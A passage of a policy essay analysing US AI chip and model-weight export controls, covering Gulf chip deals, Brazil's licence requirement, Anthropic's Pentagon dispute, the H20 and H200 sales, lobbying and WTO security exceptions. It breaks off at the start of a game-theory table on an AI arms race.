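Commerce might have had a more suitable rule for Anthropic's models if the government had not abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time. According to JD Supra, the rule covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, if they were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them for three months to reach the threshold.

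The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, in November 2026. The reasons BIS gave concerned the rule as a whole. It said in 2025 that the rule stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations by giving dozens of countries "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and trade risks. BIS described the November change as formalising the 2025 decision and noted that nobody had ever enforced the rule. The removal is therefore poor evidence that officials had come to think frontier weights were safe to export.

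The practical loss may be small, because developers already have strong commercial reasons to keep their best weights secret, and a licensing requirement would not stop theft. The control would have mattered most when a company wanted to install its model in a foreign data centre, where the weights might be easier to steal.

A future control could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

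### What open-weight models put out of reach

The Diffusion Rule left out open-weight models, because licensing does little to control a file that anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski compare these models to encryption software. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and limited its sale abroad, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source programs, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

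Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that denying access to American models drives users to Chinese ones. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, so the order can have affected only the timing of the release and the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the order. OpenRouter's customers also choose a model for each request and care a lot about price, so they may not be typical.

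How much a cut-off achieves depends on how far the best downloadable model lags behind the one withheld. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The assessment tested the model on two kinds of hacking: exploiting known flaws in a browser component and carrying out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

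| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The gap is large, so withholding the best closed models still denies an attacker some capability, but the gap may not last long. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack of this kind. About three months later, a model intended for public download did so once. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the table suggests.

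Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only at certain chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory requires 35 H100s. An intelligence service could get that many chips without much trouble, but a company serving the model to millions of people would need thousands.

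## Which governments the restrictions cover

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models applied to all foreign nationals, Canadians and Russians alike. But the chip rules distinguish between countries, and supporters often say they divide democracies from authoritarian states. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, a 2025 essay published by the Hudson Institute, calls the contest "choosing sides in the fight for digital freedom". If they are right, the countries on the US control lists should roughly match those that score badly on a standard index of democracy.

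### Control lists and political freedom

BIS groups countries by the risk it associates with them. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to countries in the groups for national security (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). The November 2026 rule added five more countries because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). None of these criteria concerns a country's political system.

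Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries on political rights and civil liberties and rates each one Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The table compares its 2025 ratings with the licence rules in late 2026.

| Country | Freedom House rating | Licence needed for advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Not Free | Yes, including for Chinese companies abroad |
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | Yes |
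| Thailand | Not Free | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Not Free | Not for the government or ten approved companies |
| Turkey | Not Free | No |
| Rwanda | Not Free | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore | Partly Free | Yes |
| Brazil | Free | Yes |
| Mongolia | Free | Yes |

The arms-embargo list fits Freedom House's ratings well. It covers more than 20 countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) names six as examples (China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan), and Freedom House rates all of them Not Free. This list matters most for AI because the limit on rented compute applies to companies from these countries wherever they operate. But a government can leave the list without becoming more democratic. The State Department removed Cambodia, which Freedom House rates Not Free, in November 2025, and BIS then took it out of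 group D:5.

The other lists match regime type poorly. Rwanda needs no licence because it is in none of the three groups. Mongolia is a democracy but belongs to D:1, along with much of the former Soviet bloc. Turkey has had the most favourable export treatment since 2011, when Freedom House rated it Partly Free, and kept that treatment after its downgrade to Not Free in 2018. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which compiles another widely used index, classifies the main cases similarly. It puts China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in its lowest category, closed autocracy, and classes Brazil as an electoral democracy.

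The Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule had the same problem. Turkel reports that Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all democracies and NATO allies, complained that the rule's tiers risked "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market".

Even China still has some access. On 20 November 2026, the day after the remote-access rule took effect, Arab News reported that the US had approved further chip sales to Chinese companies (*US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*, 2026).

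### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In November 2025 the United States authorised two Gulf companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not describe them. If each GB300 counts as one B300, 35,000 have about the same total processing performance as 124,000 H100s. That is more than 160 times the threshold at which a data centre serving Chinese companies now needs a licence.

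Humain belongs to the Saudi state's Public Investment Fund. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that on the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times what Washington had authorised. In October 2026, it and Nvidia announced a more modest plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity. The first phase was due to start by the end of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, so the Saudi government may use less of the new capacity than the total suggests.

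On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from the missile-technology group and another restricted group and put it in A:5, the group with the most favourable treatment. According to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*, it was the first Arab country to get this status. All Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now buy advanced chips without a licence. So can G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies and their Emirati subsidiaries. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. G42 and Core42 will have to apply for a new approval if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. The rule does not define what becoming an American company means, according to Squire Patton Boggs' legal analysis, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026).

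The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives military and commercial reasons for the change. The UAE became a "Major Defense Partner" in 2024 and helped the United States in its 2026 war against Iran. It has invested more than $1 trillion in the American economy and, according to BIS, runs an effective export control system. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the wider access to chips as a reward for military help.

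BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article, reports that MGX had used a cryptocurrency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The payment makes the government's stated reasons harder to accept without further evidence, though it does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment.

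The July rule also covered more than chips. Squire Patton Boggs noted that, on its face, the rule makes Emirati government bodies eligible to receive intrusion software and network surveillance tools under a licence exception, a change BIS did not highlight. The UAE has used such tools for repression. Reuters reported in 2019 that it had employed former American intelligence operatives to hack activists' and journalists' devices.

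### Why Brazil needs a licence

Brazil is the only Latin American country among the five added in November (Lucas, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*, 2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complains that the rule gives no reason for Brazil's inclusion, and suggests that the most likely one is a project at the port of Pecém, in the state of Ceará. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* points to what is apparently the same project, a data centre in Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

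If that is the reason, Brazil's political system is irrelevant, because a Chinese company can rent a building in a democracy as easily as in an autocracy. Suppliers already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to ByteDance anywhere in the world, but a licence rule for the whole country also covers local firms that might buy chips on a Chinese company's behalf.

The rule also covers many other buyers. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, stresses that it is not an embargo but could affect private data centres and a supercomputer the Brazilian government plans to buy. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud company in São Paulo can get chips more easily than the Brazilian state can. The armed forces of the UAE can also get them more easily than the Brazilian state.

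### Rivalry as the dividing line

A defender of the restrictions can reply that they are aimed at countries that are dangerous to the United States and were never meant to punish bad governments. On this view, a country is dangerous if it has both the ability to build powerful AI and a reason to use it against American interests. China has both. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have money but no frontier developer to match the American or Chinese ones, and they depend on American weapons and protection.

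Gulf buyers also accept conditions that Beijing would probably reject. In 2023 G42's chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American suppliers. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and the July approvals do not override bans on certain uses and users. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, an October 2024 rule, had already created a way for vetted data centres abroad to receive chips. Washington can revise the UAE's status at any time, though it will have less leverage over chips already delivered.

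This defence explains the pattern much better than regime type does. It accounts for the treatment of Turkey, Cambodia and the UAE, and also of Brazil once the concern about diversion is added. But it weakens the first claim in the security case, that authoritarian governments would use AI for serious harm, because the harm that officials mention most often is repression. If AI helps the police in Xinjiang identify dissidents, it can also help the police in Riyadh, and an argument based on rivalry gives no reason to care about its use in Riyadh.

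It also does not answer the argument about complicity. A democracy that wanted no part in repression would be unlikely to exempt every agency of the Emirati government from licensing, because that exempts the security services along with the health ministry.

Turkel tries to reconcile the two positions. The essay praises a partnership between American companies and MGX because, it argues, American law governs the partnership and Congress, financial regulators and the press oversee it. Those checks can reveal what the American partners do with their money, but they offer little protection to an Emirati dissident if the government in Abu Dhabi buys chips and uses them for surveillance at home.

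Officials do not always appeal to democracy. The Commerce Department justified the Gulf sales as promoting "continued American AI dominance". The charge of hypocrisy applies more to people who say the restrictions protect freedom, such as Vance when he warned about authoritarian regimes. Amodei has a related difficulty. His coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression, a test the UAE would probably fail. Yet Wired reported in 2025 that he had told Anthropic's staff the company would seek investment from Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators.

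A government can have good reasons to restrict China even if it has bad reasons to supply another autocracy. But the inconsistency makes the moral argument for the restrictions less useful for winning support abroad. Brazil has little reason to accept lost sales or delays for the sake of democracy when the UAE gets better terms.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The case for a democratic lead in AI also assumes that democracies will use the technology more responsibly than authoritarian states. A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 tested that assumption. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence systems.

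Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

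The government has a serious argument about control. An army cannot easily rely on a weapon whose maker might change it during a war, and in a democracy elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces fight. But almost any supplier that updates its software could do the same. The Pentagon's refusal does not show that it was planning mass surveillance, since officials may reject a restriction because they dislike the precedent.

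Still, the dispute weakens the claim that democratic governments will readily limit their own use of AI. Anthropic asked the government for promises on two subjects that advocates of restriction often raise about China, and the government penalised the company instead of agreeing.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system that the American company Palantir supplies, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). During the war, a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children.

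It is much less clear what part AI played in the attack on the school. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the model played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

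Based on these accounts, Maven may have proposed the school as a target because its data were old, or a person may have chosen the target and used Maven only to plan the attack. Old intelligence can also mislead officers who have no AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency.

The speed of the campaign is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that human review was inadequate. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time. If each target needed an hour of one analyst's attention, about 42 analysts working around the clock could check them all. The Pentagon's investigation would need to establish whether anyone spent an hour reviewing the school.

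### Whether democratic checks make AI less dangerous

Supporters of a democratic lead can argue that democracies are better at discovering and correcting abuses without claiming that they behave well. Turkel acknowledges political pressure on American universities and lawyers but says the country's advantage is its ability to "self-correct" through judicial review, a free press and independent research. A court can stop an unlawful programme, and voters can remove the people who ordered it.

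The dispute with the Pentagon gives this argument some support. Anthropic refused a demand from its own government, criticised it publicly, sued and won one of two rulings. A Chinese company would find this very hard, because Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and the party controls the courts. In the Minab case, reporters got American officials to describe failures that the Pentagon had not acknowledged. Other things being equal, police surveillance software is therefore less dangerous in a country where its victims can go to court and reporters can investigate it.

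But these checks work slowly, especially when a programme is secret. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The press did not expose its full scale until 2013. An appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year, well over a decade after it began.

Democratic checks also protect a country's own citizens better than they protect foreigners. Iranian parents cannot vote in American elections and have little chance of winning a case against the Pentagon in an American court. The argument is therefore stronger for domestic surveillance than for war, where foreigners bear most of the consequences of a mistake.

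AI could weaken the checks on democratic governments, because automation makes them, as well as China's government, less dependent on people who might refuse orders. Amodei proposes limits on AI use inside the United States to address this danger.

A country's political system can also change faster than its place on an export list, as Turkey's did. If a country that can now buy advanced chips freely stopped holding fair elections, American rules would not automatically end its access, and its police would keep the chips they already had.

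## Whether security is a cover for protectionism

If the restrictions depend more on rivalry than on regime type, the rivalry may be partly commercial. Protectionism shields a country's own producers from foreign competition, usually with tariffs, quotas or subsidies, and governments have often defended it on security grounds. In 2018 the first Trump administration cited national security when it put tariffs on imported steel, including steel from Canada, a military ally.

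### Sheltered companies and economic rank

Critics of export controls make two accusations, which need different evidence. Some say the controls shelter American companies from Chinese competitors. Others say the controls keep the United States at the top of the world economy, whichever companies benefit.

Export controls would be a strange way to protect Nvidia from Huawei, because they take customers away from American companies. A tariff gives domestic producers more customers by keeping foreign goods out. China accounted for 29 per cent of the world's chip sales in 2023, according to *SIA Comments to USTR Regarding the 2024 China WTO Compliance Report* (2024), a submission from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby. Controls may also strengthen foreign competitors. In a poll of economists by the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago, weighted by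 how confident they were, 63 per cent agreed that American controls would substantially raise China's presence in the industry over ten years, and 4 per cent disagreed.

But other American companies can gain. An AI developer benefits if its Chinese rivals can't get the chips to train competing models. It may also benefit as a chip buyer, because advanced chips are in short supply and those that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to Americans. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have made chipmakers serve American businesses before exporting to China. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, reportedly backed it, and Nvidia opposed it.

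Export limits have favoured domestic buyers before. China used to restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and said it did so to conserve them. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained that this gave Chinese manufacturers cheaper supplies than their foreign competitors. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against China in 2014.

Industries can also win subsidies in the name of security. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion, about $39 billion of it to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States, according to a World Economic Forum podcast. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that rivalry with China gave President Biden a way to pay for industrial policy after much of his social programme had failed in Congress. The economist Scott Wallsten said at the Technology Policy Institute panel *Chips,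 China, and the New Frontier of Industrial Policy* (2023) that he could see both the act's protectionism and companies' efforts to exploit it, but that the security threats were also real.

The accusation about economic rank requires less inference, because officials come close to confirming it. Jake Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, quotes a 2025 congressional report on Washington's efforts to sustain American leadership "while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities". He also quotes Senator Chuck Schumer, who called restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment the "best tool we have to outcompete China". Wilkins concludes that "national security" is a vague label for protecting American economic dominance.

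Defenders can answer that a strong economy pays for a strong army. That is true, but the same reasoning would make any successful foreign industry a threat, including Japanese carmaking. A security argument needs to connect a particular product to a particular harm.

The military and economic aims also lead to different policies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic version of the AI race to securing oil and the military version to building nuclear weapons. Someone who fears Chinese AI weapons would withhold chips almost regardless of the consequences, while someone who wants American companies to dominate the world market would sell China as many as it will buy. Since 2025, Washington has done some of both.

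### Four tests for a pretext

Outsiders cannot know what officials privately think, but they can compare a restriction with the reason given for it. Four questions help:

1. Does the government specify the harm?
2. Is the control no wider than the harm?
3. Does the control still bind when it costs money?
4. Can the government trade it away?

Outsiders can more easily check a security justification that names a specific harm. The November 2026 rule on rented compute is easier to check than the press release that announced it, because the rule lists particular dangers. One of them, "algorithmic theft", is partly a commercial complaint.

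The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* criticises the proposed ENFORCE Act as too broad. The bill would have let BIS control AI systems that posed a serious security risk or that someone could foreseeably modify to pose one. The paper warns that this wording might cover facial recognition for airports and banks, and recommends restricting only specific dangerous uses or the underlying models. But officials can have an honest reason for writing a broad rule, because narrow rules are easier to evade, as the earlier bans on sales to Chinese military users showed.

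The question about money matters because a government gives up nothing by banning a sale nobody wanted to make. The question about trading is harder to apply, because governments also bargain over real dangers. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up missiles in return for the other doing the same. It matters whether the government receives something that reduces the danger.

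A control that fails these tests isn't necessarily protectionist. Officials may have drafted it carelessly, kept the evidence secret or disagreed among themselves.

### Selling the H20 and the H200

The deals over Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips are the best cases for applying the tests, because the government first treated the sales as dangerous and then charged for allowing them.

When the US government stopped unlicensed H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Jensen Huang then lobbied President Trump in person, repeating his argument that China should depend on American chips. The government allowed sales to resume that summer and in August agreed to take 15 per cent of the proceeds. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had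 negotiated the figure down. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term had already called the resumption of sales "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark offended officials in Beijing, where it recalled the opium trade, and they told Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

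The argument about dependence could justify selling the H20, but it doesn't explain the payment. Nvidia's 15 per cent payment doesn't reduce any danger the chip poses to American security, and if the chip poses none, Washington had no security reason to stop the sales. A charge could make sense if officials set it to match the harm, as with a tax on pollution, but the president and a chief executive haggled over this one, so it is unlikely to be an estimate of harm.

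For the H200, the administration raised the government's share to 25 per cent and used an import tariff to collect it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that another law forbids BIS to charge for licences. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the government could tax them as imports by requiring them to pass through the United States for testing. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives the tariff's limits for processing performance and memory speed. These limits are so narrow that they cover little besides the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X, and chips for American data centres are exempt.

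The president imposed this tariff under a law that lets him adjust imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service says it is debatable whether the law allows a tariff meant to collect a fee rather than reduce imports. The security reason is especially weak here because the chips were bound for China and entered the country only because the government required it.

The licensing rule itself has more to do with security. Exporters must check their customers, describe the buyers' physical security and prevent forbidden users from gaining remote access. But they must also show that exports won't delay American orders, and that the chips going to China have less than half the total processing performance of those shipped to American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to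 China* (2026) says sales to approved customers will "strengthen national security". Putting American buyers first may help the United States stay ahead in AI, but a protectionist policy to help AI companies would do the same.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to Chinese-linked companies, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked for. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

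These approvals are hard to reconcile with the November rule, which requires a foreign data centre to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with the equivalent of more than about 760 H200s. BIS had approved the sale of 150,000 to Tencent, almost 200 times as many. The rules do not formally contradict each other, because both kinds of access need a licence. But if renting out 760 chips deserves scrutiny, then selling 150,000, which American officials can't switch off later, needs a good explanation.

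It is also unclear how much scrutiny the applications received. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia says that the process took more than six months and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

In July Kessler told Congress that exports of the approved chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology,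 though several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion, the government collected about $600 million. It spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so the tariff would fund it for less than an hour. Revenue is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the policy. Huang's lobbying, the wish for a trade deal and a sincere belief in making China dependent are all more plausible reasons.

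The H20 and H200 deals fail the tests about money and trading. They show that the administration let commercial interests and diplomacy loosen a security control, but not that commercial interests created it. They also count against the idea that Washington restricts chips to help Nvidia, because Nvidia asked for fewer restrictions.

The November rule is stronger evidence that the government will put security ahead of revenue. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia, however, expected demand elsewhere to make up the difference. The government also issued the rule during the uproar over Megaspeed, when doing nothing would have been politically damaging, so a better test will be whether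 it enforces the rule once the uproar has passed.

### Controls as bargaining chips

Washington has traded away other controls too, including its limits on chip-design software in the 2025 deal over rare-earth magnets. In September 2025, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, because a listed company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. Although that reason had not changed, BIS suspended the extension for a year in November as part of a truce in which China suspended new rare-earth controls.

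Defenders of these trades have a reasonable case. Rare-earth magnets go into fighter jets and missiles as well as cars, so a shortage would also have harmed American security. Officials may have judged that harm more urgent than the one the controls prevented. This defence is stronger for trades that secured magnets than for those that secured a share of Nvidia's revenue, which does nothing to reduce the danger from the chips.

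Trading away security controls has drawbacks even when the exchange is fair. It encourages Beijing to build up more leverage, since leverage has worked. Some former officials, speaking publicly or to Congressional Research Service analysts, worried about exchanging security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, and noted that the United States used to reject Chinese attempts to negotiate on those terms. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a problem for allies. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan plan their industries around American rules, which is difficult when the president relaxes controls that Congress is trying to tighten.

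Some members of Congress want to make the controls harder to trade away. The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS could license advanced chips for China and six other countries. Mast compared the chip sales to missile sales, which Congress already reviews. Officials could still trade the controls away, but they would have to defend the decision in public before the chips shipped.

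### What trade law allows

In principle, an international court could decide whether a security argument is a pretext. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, bans most limits on exports as well as imports and requires members to treat one another equally. Article XXI exempts action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, to arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or to a war or "other emergency in international relations".

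For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review such a decision. The United States maintains that each country judges for itself. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that view in Ukraine's case against Russia for blocking goods in transit. The panel said that it could decide whether an emergency existed and that the measure had to be a plausible response to it, but it otherwise left the choice of measure to the government. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly amounted to an emergency since 2014.

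Later panels found limits to this freedom. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia had an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but found that the emergency did not explain its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. On 9 December 2022 panels ruled against the American steel tariffs, finding that a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency in international relations.

Three days later, China filed its complaint about the October 2022 chip controls. It accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Kanth's *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (2022). China's commerce ministry said that the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains", as The Sun's *China starts WTO dispute against US chip export curbs* reports. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) replied that the WTO was "not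 the appropriate forum" for security matters, in a statement quoted by PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. USTR's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending.

The United States would have a better defence for its chip controls than it had for its steel tariffs. It could argue that sales of advanced chips indirectly supply the PLA, and cite military-civil fusion and PLA tenders. China could reply that most buyers are ordinary companies and that the rules cover the whole country. It could also ask why Washington allows chip sales to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, and takes a share of the revenue.

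A WTO ruling would probably change little. A government that loses can appeal, but the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. A ruling has no legal force while an appeal is pending, as happened when the United States appealed the steel rulings.

Beijing also has a poor record of following the principle it invokes. In a submission to the American trade office, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) described Chinese subsidies for domestic chipmakers, requirements to use Chinese chips and discriminatory technical standards. The association represents competitors of those chipmakers, but Beijing's limits on H200 imports fit its description. Zhang (2026) reports that in spring 2026 a Chinese planning agency also blocked Meta's proposed purchase of Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese developers. This makes China's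 complaint look self-interested, but Washington may still have defined national security too broadly.

### Who lobbies for what

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, in their 2026 study *When the Chips Are Down*, describe technology companies and investors as "power brokers" in the supposed AI race between the United States and China. One of the co-authors presents much of the argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Companies that disagree about chips have all used the race to argue for what they want:

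| Company | What it asks for | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Fewer limits on chip exports | Sales to China |
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip exports | Weaker Chinese rivals |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Lower costs and more customers |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Military contracts |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Less regulation of AI | Higher returns on its investments |

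OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, and invoked it in every one. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, its chief executive Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals a "critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them government support.

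These examples show that companies use fear of China to promote unrelated policies. They are weaker evidence about where the export controls came from. Transformer traces the October 2022 controls mainly to officials and policy researchers, including Tarun Chhabra, who later worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had not released a chatbot by then, so the rules can hardly have been meant to protect its market.

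Some of the researchers also had a common funder. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that influenced the Biden administration's thinking, and it has close links with Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism and discloses the connection.

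Nvidia and Anthropic have the clearest interests in chip rules, and some of each company's claims are in tension. Nvidia says China has enough domestic chips for its military, but the more chips China can make, the less it will depend on Nvidia. Anthropic's paper on 2028 treats compute as the critical bottleneck, but the company also says its Chinese rivals have stayed close partly through distillation, which chip controls alone would not prevent.

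Profit alone does not explain either company's position. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere, so it loses customers that other developers can take. Nvidia opposed the chip rules but designed new products to comply with them, as investors would expect any chipmaker to do. The revenue Anthropic has given up makes it slightly more likely that its position is sincere, but it could still be overestimating the threat.

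An advocate who stands to gain from a restriction can still be right that it is needed. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, spent years opposing limits on these chemicals. In 1986, when it was well placed to sell substitutes, it began to support an international agreement. Its competitors had reason to be suspicious, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and the ban worked. DuPont had a commercial interest both when it was wrong and when it was right, so people had to judge its position by measurements of the ozone layer.

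## Whether restriction starts or slows an arms race

Even a well-intentioned restriction can leave a country less safe if its rival responds in kind. Critics fear that treating AI as a contest with China will push both governments to build systems more powerful than they can control, because each worries that the other will build them first. Defenders of restriction reply that a rival short of chips cannot race very hard.

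### When reassurance can work

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that the other responds in kind, even if neither wants a fight. A country that builds missile defences to protect its cities also weakens its rival's ability to retaliate, so the rival builds more missiles. Chip controls can have a similar effect. The United States withholds chips to keep better AI from the Chinese military, the Chinese government concludes that the United States wants to hold China back, and China spends more on AI.

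Suppose the United States and China can each either race to build the most powerful AI or hold back. The first number in each cell of the table is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
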